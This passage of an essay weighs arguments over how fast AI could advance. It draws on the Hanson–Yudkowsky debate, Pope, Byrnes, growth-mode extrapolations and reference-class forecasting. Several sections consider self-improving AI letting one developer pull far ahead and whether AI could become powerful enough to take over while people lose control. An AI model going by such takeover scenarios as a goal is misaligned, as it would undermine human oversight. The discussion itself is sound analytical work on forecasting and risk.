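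Ngo's critique shows that selecting for usefulness doesn't guarantee steady progress. But AI companies have far more people looking for improvements now than when researchers neglected neural networks, and a successful idea earns a lot of money. A simple and powerful change is therefore less likely to go undiscovered for long, though people could still overlook one that looks useless until several other pieces are in place.

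### Pope: culture removed a bottleneck

Christiano explains the human leap by what natural selection favoured, whereas Pope argues that culture began to preserve some of the learning that had been lost whenever an animal died. Pope supports this with a rough calculation. A brain that makes two small updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

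An enormous amount of learning was already taking place, so when people became able to keep some of it, progress could speed up abruptly without any sudden change in the brain. The exact numbers don't matter much, since nobody knows how to compare an update in a brain with a generation of natural selection.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training large models and keep the results, instead of training billions of small models and deleting them. They often train a new model from scratch, but Pope argues that reusing the old work would save relatively little. If each model takes ten times as much computing as the last, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much as the new one ($1/10 + 1/100 + \dots$).

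Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to fish for termites and crack nuts by watching their elders, but chimpanzees haven't gone on to build anything more complicated, so passing on knowledge can't be enough by itself. Ngo's point about accuracy could explain the difference, because a skill that is lost after being passed on a few times can't build up over hundreds of generations. But researchers have other explanations for the rise of humans, including larger groups, competition to outwit one another and selection against aggression. Pope's account is plausible, but Pope is more confident about the cause than the evidence allows.

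AI may still have a smaller version of the same bottleneck. A group of mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. But a deployed AI model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, so what an agent works out during one task is lost unless somebody saves it or uses it in training. A cheap and reliable way for models to keep learning from their own work could speed up progress considerably. The gain would probably be much smaller than the one humans made, since developers can already save transcripts and train the next model on them.

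Pope names two ways in which AI progress could speed up suddenly. AI could help design itself, or AI systems could repeatedly improve the data they learn from. Neither process would repeat what happened to our ancestors, so the human case is weak evidence of how fast or dangerous either would be.

### Byrnes: a simple core that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack, and that once somebody discovers it, AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within two years, and perhaps much faster.

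The main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks it works as one general learning method that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building it have to fit in our genes. Eight billion people now have essentially the same brain design, and any of them who wants to become an engineer or steer a new kind of robot can learn how without a brain redesigned for the job.

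Byrnes expects a system based on the same principles to need very little hardware, perhaps a single graphics chip from a gaming computer. Once the approach was producing impressive results, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. The difference comes from how the systems learn. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing, so they become useful early, but it may then be hard to improve them further. A system that had to work everything out for itself would take longer to become useful, but by the time it reached human level, it would already have a method for surpassing that level.

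The brain proves that a very different and much more efficient kind of learning is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or around 750 megabytes. That is smaller than a large AI model, but the model's weights store what it has learned, whereas the genome mostly stores how to build a body that can learn. A fairer comparison is with the program that trains the model, which is far smaller than 750 megabytes. So a learning method could fit easily into the genome and still be too complicated for researchers to discover soon.

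Chimpanzees also pose a problem for this argument. Their cortex has the same basic structure as ours, so the difference between us must come from something other than its learning method, such as size, motivation or culture. An AI system with a "core" like the cortex might also need whatever makes this difference.

Byrnes uses Nicaraguan Sign Language to show that people do more than imitate. Deaf children who came together in new Nicaraguan schools from the late 1970s created a language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. This is good evidence that children can add structure that wasn't in what they learned. But these children did it together, and younger children who joined later made the language more complex, so the case is also an example of cultural accumulation.

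An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes admits that valuable inventions seldom go undiscovered for long, but mentions exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also noted in 2025 that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize.

The proof of November 2026 is consistent with that point, since it did take people more than 160 years. But it counts against another of Byrnes's expectations, that language models would remain helpful tools for researchers, like search engines, and never become good enough to work as researchers themselves. Claude did much more than a search engine does. If language models can make major discoveries in mathematics, they may also help to find a better way of learning. The sudden change Byrnes describes would then be more likely to come from today's AI than from outside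 it.

### Who can copy an advance?

The argument from chimpanzees is also about who benefits, since humans gained enormously and chimpanzees did not. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson attributed this difference to the barrier between species. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes for early humans' better brains, so the improvement could spread only as humans themselves spread. Later inventions spread between groups of people by imitation, which limited how far the inventors could get ahead.

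Barriers between species aren't always complete. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have inherited around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours. Genes must have passed in both directions, but the Neanderthals still disappeared. So being able to share some improvements doesn't guarantee survival.

Hanson listed several factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Information leaks shrink a lead because rivals can copy what works, and common standards make the leaked information easier to use. A lead grows if early success helps a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added another factor, which is how quickly a competitor can turn its output into a means of producing more.

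The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart is Hanson's main example. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. But the team didn't take over the computer industry. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its ideas became useful through thousands of small improvements by other people. Yudkowsky thinks the feedback was too weak in this case because better tools didn't improve the team's brains.

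The barriers between AI developers are weaker than those between species. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and some companies release their models' weights. A company can also train a model on a rival model's answers. But secrecy, the cost of chips and legal restrictions can delay copying, and the same delay matters more when progress is faster.

Suppose rivals always need three months to copy the leader's advances. If the leader's systems double their performance every year, the leader will be ahead by a factor of $2^{1/4}$, or about 19%. If they double it every week, they will double it 13 times in three months, and the leader will be ahead by a factor of about 8,000. So self-improving AI could let one developer pull far ahead even if the others copied its advances as quickly as they do now.

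The barrier between AI systems and people is stronger. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that even if AI systems traded improvements with one another, a human couldn't install a better cortex or faster neurons. In this respect humans would be in the chimpanzees' position. Unlike chimpanzees, people own the AI systems and can use what they produce. How much this protects people depends on whether they keep control of the systems, which we can't infer from the history of chimpanzees.

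### The search, the mind and the effects

A 2021 framework, which builds on a distinction Byrnes drew, separates the search that produces a mind, the mind itself and the effects on the world. This makes it easier to see where AI differs from human evolution.

| Level | Human evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| The search | Natural selection favours whatever helps individuals reproduce | Developers select for usefulness, but partly through tests and training tasks that stand in for it |
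| The mind | Brains have limited size and speed, and nobody can copy one | Developers can enlarge a model, run it faster and copy it exactly |
| The effects | Humans spread among species that couldn't copy them | AI enters an economy with rivals, customers, owners and laws |

The differences between how natural selection and AI developers search for useful abilities mostly make a sudden leap less likely. Developers can look for abilities that natural selection ignored, and they can study humans to see which ones matter. Ngo's objections weaken this contrast but don't refute it.

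The differences between human brains and AI models mostly suggest that AI will progress faster. A larger brain makes birth more dangerous and needs more food, so greater intelligence could spread only if its benefits outweighed these drawbacks. A company can give an AI model more chips if it can pay for them. AI has also acquired its abilities in a different order from our ancestors, who could see, move and handle objects long before they had language. Language models learned to write before they could control a body, so there's little reason to expect AI to have chimpanzee-like intelligence just before it becomes as capable as a human.

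The effects are the hardest to predict, because they depend on what forecasters measure. The efficiency of LED lamps rose very quickly from the 1990s, about 30 years after the first ones appeared. But the efficiency of the best available lighting rose much more smoothly, since other kinds of lamp had been improving in the meantime. Similarly, one kind of AI could improve abruptly while the economy kept growing at about its usual rate.

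Yudkowsky expects laws and slow institutions to hold back the use of AI at first. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if testing and approving it still take months. He and Christiano disagree more about when AI will transform the economy than about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano expects the transformation to come before AI is powerful enough to take over, while Yudkowsky thinks AI could become that powerful when the economy still looks fairly normal.

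## Accelerations in growth from animal brains to industry

In the 2008 debate, Hanson grouped past events by how much each raised the rate of growth, while Yudkowsky grouped them by how each changed the search for new designs. Hanson's list includes animal brains, humans, farming and industry, but not fire, writing or computers. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that such inventions helped to sustain growth without changing its long-run pace.

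### Two million years of world product

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world product, the total value of what people produce in a year, over the past two million years. Nobody recorded it for nearly all of that time, so the economic historian Brad DeLong had estimated it from population. Because most people in the past lived close to subsistence, twice as many people produced about twice as much. Hanson replaced the oldest figures in DeLong's series with newer estimates. The resulting 54 data points are measured in subsistence incomes.

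Hanson then fitted a sum of exponentials:

$$Y(t) = \sum_i A_i \, 2^{t/d_i}$$

Each term has a starting size, $A_i$, and a doubling time, $d_i$. A large, slow term dominates until a smaller, faster one overtakes it. Suppose hunting supports a million people and doubles every 250,000 years, while farming supports one person and doubles every 1,000 years. Farming catches up after about 20 doublings, or 20,000 years, while hunting grows by only about 6%. After that, the whole economy doubles roughly every 1,000 years.

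Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning. It seemed to be there only because the shift from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum. Hanson therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode, $x$, with a new one, $y$:

$$\left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

When $a$ is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A large $a$ makes the switch sudden, and an $a$ near zero makes it very slow. Three terms were now enough, with an average error of 1.7%. The best value of $a$ for the change from hunting to farming was 2.4, a fairly sudden switch. Hanson finds this reasonable because hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry it was 0.094, a much slower switch, perhaps because industry and farming improved each other.

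| Mode | What grew | Doubling time, four-term sum | Doubling time, flexible formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brain | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | World product | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | World product | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | World product | 58 years | Not needed |
| Industry | World product | 15 years | 6.3 years |

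The brain figure comes from fossils and measures something different from the other growth figures. Over the past 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Hanson measures relative size as brain volume divided by the two-thirds power of body volume, so the two rates combine to $1/50 + (2/3)/70$ doublings of brain size per million years, or one doubling about every 34 million years.

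The largest brain belongs to one species at a time, whereas world product is a total. Hanson acknowledges that growth in the largest brain isn't obviously growth in world product, and includes it because human economies couldn't begin until brains reached human size. The result also depends on the measure chosen, since the hunting economy doubled about 136 times as fast as the largest brain but 280 times as fast as the largest body. It seems safer to extrapolate without the brain row.

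### What comes after 15 years

In *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson rounds the doubling times to a quarter of a million years for hunting, 1,000 years for farming and 15 years for industry. The speed-ups are then

$$\frac{250{,}000}{1{,}000} = 250 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}000}{15} \approx 67.$$

If the next speed-up falls in the same range, world product will double every $15/250$ to $15/67$ years, or roughly every three to twelve weeks. After one year, the economy would be about 22 times as large at the slower rate and about 100,000 times as large at the faster rate.

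Hanson's estimates of the doubling time have varied. His 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years. In the paper, the four-term sum allows about two and a half weeks to four years, while the flexible formula gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Both formulas fit the same 54 points almost equally well, yet the longest of these doubling times is about 160 times the shortest.

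The IEEE Spectrum article said a week to a month, but its own figures give an upper end of three months (15 years divided by 60, the smaller of its two speed-ups). The range fits much better with the flexible formula's 6.3 years in place of 15. Hanson later described the article's opening as a bit too bold. The published version said that he expected a change more dramatic than farming or industry, whereas the draft had said only that one "may" come.

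The date is even less certain. By Hanson's count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and, by 2008, ten times under industry. On that count, the next mode was overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the next mode begins around 2075. In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson says only "sometime in the next few centuries".

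#### Why growth might jump

Hanson also attributes the steady growth within each mode to two effects that roughly cancel. People use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy tries out more ideas, which speeds it up. Most inventions improve only a small part of the economy, so they can't change the overall rate. Something that replaced human labour could, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. A factory could turn out machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children.

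Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a similar feedback in economic models. If machines can do the work of people, more output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output. This inside-view argument is a better reason to expect rapid growth than the two earlier speed-ups, because it would hold even if farming and industry had nothing in common. But it depends on machines replacing nearly all kinds of labour, because any necessary task that only people could do would hold back growth.

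Growth rates for the whole world don't show who would gain from an acceleration. In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson (2008) put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and estimated that Yudkowsky would put it at over 10%. They differed largely because they disagreed about how easily rivals could copy advances, which world growth rates also can't show.

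### Trying the method on earlier transitions

A forecaster using this method in 1700 would have known of one speed-up in the growth of world product, the factor of 250 between hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 1,000 years by 250 gives four years for the next mode, but industry's doubling time turned out to be 15 years. The forecast would have been wrong by a factor of almost four, whereas a forecast of continued growth at farming's rate would have been wrong by a factor of 67.

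An error of that size matters a lot when growth compounds. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 100-fold in a century, while one that doubles every four years grows about 34-million-fold.

The method does worse on timing. In the flexible formula, farming overtook hunting around 4900 BC and doubled about every 900 years. Hunting had lasted for nine doublings, each much longer than farming's. If farming had also lasted for nine, industry would have taken over around AD 3200.

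Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to data from before 1900. The four-term sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the flexible formula predicted 22-fold. The actual growth was 37-fold. The sum's prediction is impressive, but industry had been growing for more than a century by 1900. The test therefore shows that the sum can extend a growth mode that has already begun, which is easier than predicting a new one.

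The flexible formula, which Hanson preferred and which produced the most extreme forecasts, of doublings every week or two, fits more recent growth poorly. It implied that industry's contribution would equal the older economy's in 2020, when world growth should have been midway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.7% a year. According to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expected 3.1% in 2026.

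### Two speed-ups and very old numbers

If the next speed-up comes from the same process as the last two, each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one in size. The chance that the next falls between the last two, 67 and 250, is therefore only one in three. The range of three to twelve weeks is too narrow even if every number used to calculate it is right.

The numbers for hunting are very uncertain. Hanson's series has only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC. They are about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. These estimates, together with about four million people at the start of farming, imply a doubling every 220,000 to 250,000 years. The starting figure could be badly wrong without changing the forecast much. If there were 100,000 people two million years ago, the doubling time would be about 375,000 years, and the shortest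 forecast would fall from three weeks to two.

A bigger problem is that three numbers can't show whether growth was steady. The genetic study Hanson relied on concluded only that it couldn't reject exponential growth. If the hunting population stayed flat for most of that time and occasionally jumped, it had no characteristic doubling time to compare with farming's.

Hanson didn't claim much certainty. In a comment to Yudkowsky, Hanson gave a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2 that the series would not continue roughly as before, so a break would be only "one or two bits of surprise". The paper's later version, Hanson (2000), says the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century. The 2008 article adds that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but foolish to ignore the ones we see. These caveats fairly answer the charge of overconfidence, and they also mean that the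 growth record alone isn't a good enough reason to plan for an economy that doubles every month.

### One smooth curve instead of steps

History may not have distinct modes at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. Without its random shocks and a smaller correction, the model is

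$$\text{growth rate} = sY^B,$$

where $Y$ is world product and $s$ and $B$ are constants. If $B$ is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. One reason this might happen is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it.

Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, so each doubling takes $2^{-0.55}$, or about 68%, as long as the one before. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019. The next doubling would then take 13 years and the one after that nine, and all the remaining doublings together would take

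$$19 \times \frac{0.68}{1-0.68} \approx 41 \text{ years.}$$

Output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, because the fitted curve implies faster growth than the world has had recently. The model also gives a probability of about $10^{-69}$ that growth never explodes. This probability assumes the model is correct, so it isn't evidence for the model.

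Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. One reading of the curve is that output could still grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, and another is that the economy could use up something it needs and collapse. Earlier curves of this kind have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. A little over eight billion people were alive on that day. The best curve of this type in Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004.

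Hanson's four exponentials fitted the past much better than that curve, which had an average error of 10%. But they had a large advantage, because they have eight adjustable numbers and the curve has three.

Recent history is more helpful in choosing between them. Hanson pointed out that the growth rate was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, whereas a smooth acceleration should have raised it. Roodman accepts that steady growth is a puzzle for the smooth-acceleration model, but replies that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than a constant rate. The past two centuries could then be a temporary pause in the acceleration, though this becomes less plausible the longer growth stays near 3%.

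Productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, may not grow exponentially even within a mode. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year. If productivity starts at 100, after 50 years it reaches 200 by gaining two points a year, but 269 by growing 2% a year.

For the distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) finds that productivity rose by a constant amount each year within a given period, and by more in some periods than in others. This is consistent with Hanson's rare breaks but not with the fixed doubling times on which the extrapolation depends. It doesn't directly refute Hanson, because he uses world product, which also depends on the number of people and machines.

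### Whether farming mattered because of writing

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky agrees that farming was a turning point, but he credits its later effects rather than the rise in output. He doubts that a hundred times as many people would accumulate knowledge a hundred times as fast, especially before they could write. In his account, settled farmers traded with the same people repeatedly and began to record debts, and those records led to writing. Surplus food also supported specialists, who could think about one subject for a lifetime.

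Yudkowsky calls this kind of sequence a cascade, in which one change makes a different one possible. He contrasts it with a cycle, which repeats the same step, as when a farmer sows part of each harvest. Economists can measure cycles because the steps repeat, but discoveries such as calculus are harder to count because making the same one again adds nothing. On this view, growth figures could leave out the changes that matter most for AI.

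In *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson argues that any explanation of these accelerations has to fit the dates. People farmed for thousands of years before the earliest known writing, so writing can't easily explain why growth sped up when farming began. Anyone who credits writing with the Industrial Revolution has to explain why it had so little effect on growth before 1800. Hanson guesses that the important innovations of the farming era were carried by the crops and animals themselves. Better seeds, for example, could let people settle a whole new territory, while better shoes helped only a little. Hanson suspects that growth sped up again with industry because networks of experts shared what they knew, at first about farming.

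The dates are a good argument about what caused growth, but they don't contradict Yudkowsky, who is explaining something different and claims that farming led to writing, not the reverse. If self-improving AI resembles writing, it could greatly speed up discovery while output keeps growing at its usual rate for a long time.

### Faster AI in an ordinary economy

By several measures, AI has improved faster since about 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length was doubling about every three and a half months among recent models, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, has also risen faster since 2024.

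Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no sign of the acceleration in one of four measures, a set of unusual programming problems that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools.

World output shows nothing similar. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that in December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years. At 3.2% a year, output doubles in 22 years, compared with Hanson's 15 years.

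The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Adding the full 0.6 points to world growth would shorten the doubling time to just under 19 years. Fewer than 10% of people use AI every day at work, and most firms that have adopted it haven't yet reorganised their work around it.

AI has already raised growth in another way, because companies are spending so much on data centres and chips. That spending counts as output even if the data centres never make anyone more productive. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) quotes the IMF as saying it "remains to be seen" whether the boom will lead to faster productivity growth.

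The doubling time of three and a half months in METR's figures is about 15 weeks, not far from the forecast of three to twelve weeks for the next mode, so the figures might seem to show that mode beginning. Hanson's paper suggests detecting a new mode by looking for a small part of the old economy that is already growing at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double.

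But a model that can handle a task twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as much value, and nobody knows how to convert points on Epoch's index into output. Hanson also warns that processes that grow much faster than the economy almost always slow down when they reach the economy's limits. For AI, those limits include the supply of chips and electricity.

Ordinary growth in 2026 is also weak evidence that no transition is coming. Suppose a new sector makes up a thousandth of the world economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. In the first year it adds 0.1 percentage points to world growth, less than forecasters' routine revisions. After five years it adds about 2.6 points, and during the eleventh it becomes larger than the rest of the economy. Such a change would show up in output figures only a few years before it became enormous.

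In *AI is Acceleration*, a post from February 2026, Hanson says that recent events have taught us little about AI's social effects, rather than treating recent progress as a vindication. Hanson argues that AI mostly brings forward changes that were coming anyway, including a fall in wages. When AI can replace nearly all human labour, Hanson expects pay to drop to what it costs to run the AI, which is well below what a person needs to live on. This prediction depends on how cheaply people can copy AI workers, not on the history of growth. Hanson says people should want insurance against suddenly losing their jobs.

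## Which past events AI should be compared with

Hanson took an outside view by extrapolating from past accelerations. Much of the trust in outside views comes from experiments on smaller matters, such as student essays and Christmas shopping.

### Where past cases predict well

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they thought most likely, and just under half finished by the date they predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

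In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. But when the psychologists had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71% of their remarks were about plans for the task and only 7% were about the past.

Past cases can predict new ones very well. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. The researchers also asked when the students had finished similar work, and the students said one day before the deadline.

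In the Christmas shopping experiment that Buehler and Griffin (2003) published in *Planning, personality, and prediction*, one group described exactly where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group only gave a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before. Detailed planning therefore made predictions worse, but nobody had told the more accurate group to think about earlier years.

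One of the 1994 experiments was a more direct test. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who received no special instructions finished an average of 1.3 days later than they had predicted. Those who first recalled past assignments did hardly any better. A third group recalled past assignments, then had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and describe how that might happen. Their average error was 0.1 days.

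However, their individual predictions were no more accurate. The predictions were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the first group, but they were now as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The students remembered typically finishing assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one roughly three days before a one-week deadline and five days before a two-week one, so copying their past record exactly would have made their predictions much too late. Observers who predicted when other students would finish relied more on past experience, and they also guessed too late.

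These experiments show that past cases can correct a known bias towards optimism. This correction is less useful for AI, because we don't know which way forecasters are biased. For example, the versatile robots Moravec predicted are long overdue, but many people were surprised by how soon AI proved famous theorems.

Yudkowsky explained in 2010 why the method works for homework. If a student turned in the last three assignments one, one and two days before the deadline, the next will probably come in a day or two early as well, because the same habits produce all of them. It is like drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn from it.

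Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue, *The Outside View’s Domain*, considers how well past cases predict new ones as the two become less alike. Someone who has watched many people sleep for eight hours can expect the same of the next person, but should be less confident about a cat. One character objects that every software manager will then claim their project is as different from other projects as a cat is from a human. The other replies that such managers are fools, which may be true but doesn't help anyone decide which differences matter.

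Yudkowsky later suggested that a forecaster is merely drawing an analogy when the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. This is a sensible minimum test, but a new case can pass it too easily when the past cases are very different. For example, the first replicator and human intelligence have so little in common that AI may differ from either no more than they differ from each other. The past cases also need to be similar enough to make a shared outcome likely.

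### Reference class tennis

Also in 2010, taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, applied the outside view to the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will transform the world. taw classed it with beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. taw added that belief in almost omnipotent beings had the same record, and invited readers to find a convincing class in which the singularity was likely, but doubted that they would.

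The argument has some force, because looking at how similar beliefs turned out provides an independent check. People who expected the end of the world often had detailed reasons too, and rechecking those reasons wouldn't have revealed their mistake.

But a list of prophecies is mostly evidence about how reliable prophets are. Several readers pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, whether or not anyone had prophesied it. Nearly all predictions of a transformed world may well fail even if the world is sometimes transformed. taw's class is therefore a reason to distrust predictions based on little more than hope or fear, but a much weaker reason to distrust those based on evidence, such as tests of working AI systems.

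Yudkowsky replied that the belief that the future will be just like the past also has a success rate of zero. As one reader objected, someone can doubt the singularity without believing that nothing will change. Another reader proposed collecting earlier long-term forecasts about science and technology and checking how they turned out. This would be a much better reference class than taw's, because it would compare arguments about technology with each other.

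In a longer reply, Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the shift from evolved to human design, which would suggest that people who expect things to continue roughly as before end up looking far too conservative. Hanson could answer with farming, and taw with the prophecies of the Book of Daniel. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that AI had belonged to their reference class.

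He also objected to using the outside view to end a discussion. Forecasters can reasonably ignore a student's excuses because they know how such excuses have turned out before. Nobody has a comparable record showing that arguments about the inner workings of AI make forecasts worse.

Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly. This avoids having to choose a class of past events arbitrarily. But that prediction is vague only about the date and is otherwise very strong. Without similar cases, it is also hard to tell whether the causal reasoning behind it is sound.

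### Hammers and hemlock

The underlying disagreement was about what makes two events similar. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that similarity depends on the question being asked. If a hammer and a mask have the same texture and colours, that matters to someone choosing wall decorations but not to someone who has to carry them. Hanson concluded that we could learn something about AI from farming and industry, despite their differences, as long as all three shared the features that matter for growth.

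Hanson took those features from research on economic growth. Thousands of economists had spent decades testing the ideas in that research on other systems where growing knowledge speeds up further growth. Yudkowsky had developed his ideas about search and design largely by himself, and few others had tried them.

Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that choosing a category already requires a theory of what causes what. He argued that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI comes close to assuming that they will behave alike. He also pointed out that Hanson's hammer examples involved examining the hammer directly. People judge how hard a tool is to carry by imagining putting it in a bag, and realise that shape matters as well as weight and volume. A thin ten-foot pin, for example, has hardly any volume but would be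 very awkward to carry.

His main example was the death of Socrates. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A chemist who had never seen anyone drink hemlock could predict it by working out how one of its molecules disrupts the connection between nerves and muscles. Similarly, an event can be new as a whole but predictable from its familiar parts.

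One reader complained that the example compared a child's reasoning with a graduate's, and asked how much anyone knew about the mechanics of the case at hand. The question is worth asking about both positions. The chemist's prediction works because chemists have studied many similar molecules. Nobody in 2008 had comparable knowledge of self-improving AI. Developers now know far more about how AI systems learn, but they still don't know whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on this.

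Hanson's categories have a similar weakness. Economists tested them on economies in which people did the inventing, so we can't tell from those tests how well the categories would work if machines did most of it.

#### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed dropping the term "outside view" altogether. Someone had told him that because no one had ever seen AI take off, people could study it only with the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since an outside view would need past takeoffs to draw on.

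Kokotajlo found that people used "outside view" for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. One well-known model for predicting when advanced AI would arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People gave the other methods credit for the success of reference classes in experiments. Kokotajlo did not object to most of these methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using.

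One commenter replied that speakers usually make their method clear, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. They also worried that people who gave up poor outside views might adopt even worse inside views. Yudkowsky expected people to relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting".

Kokotajlo's proposed change of vocabulary won't stop anyone from choosing a convenient reference class, but it seems useful. People who say "I'm using a reference class" invite others to ask which cases are in it and why. They can avoid that question more easily by saying "The outside view says AI is unlikely to change much."

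### AI as another electricity

The most important alternative to the evolutionary comparisons is to compare AI with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, computers and the internet, which many parts of an economy can use and build on. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" in this sense. They accepted that its effects could be large, as electricity's were, but thought these would probably take decades because people and organisations have to change how they work.

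Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share didn't reach half until about 1920. Factories had been arranged around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

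General-purpose technologies form a larger class than any of the evolutionary ones. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 such technologies in 2005. Their list includes the domestication of plants and the steam engine, so it overlaps with the accelerations from which Hanson predicts that output will double within weeks or months. The same events can therefore support a forecast of slow adoption or one of explosive growth, depending on which other events are grouped with them.

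Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani later extended the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will mostly determine the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They want institutions to reform and societies to become more resilient.

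So far, the economic record fits the comparison of AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. World growth is close to its usual rate, and most firms that have adopted AI haven't reorganised their work around it. The comparison is weakest where AI is easiest to adopt. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can plan a reorganisation and do some of the new work itself. AI companies can also use AI in their own research without waiting for other industries. General-purpose technologies therefore seem a better guide to how soon hospitals and builders will change than to how soon AI will improve itself.

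### Cases chosen by their outcome

All these classes can mislead if people choose the cases because of how they turned out. Suppose 40 inventions had looked equally promising in advance, and two of them greatly increased growth. Someone who listed only those two would conclude that such inventions always do so, although only 5% did.

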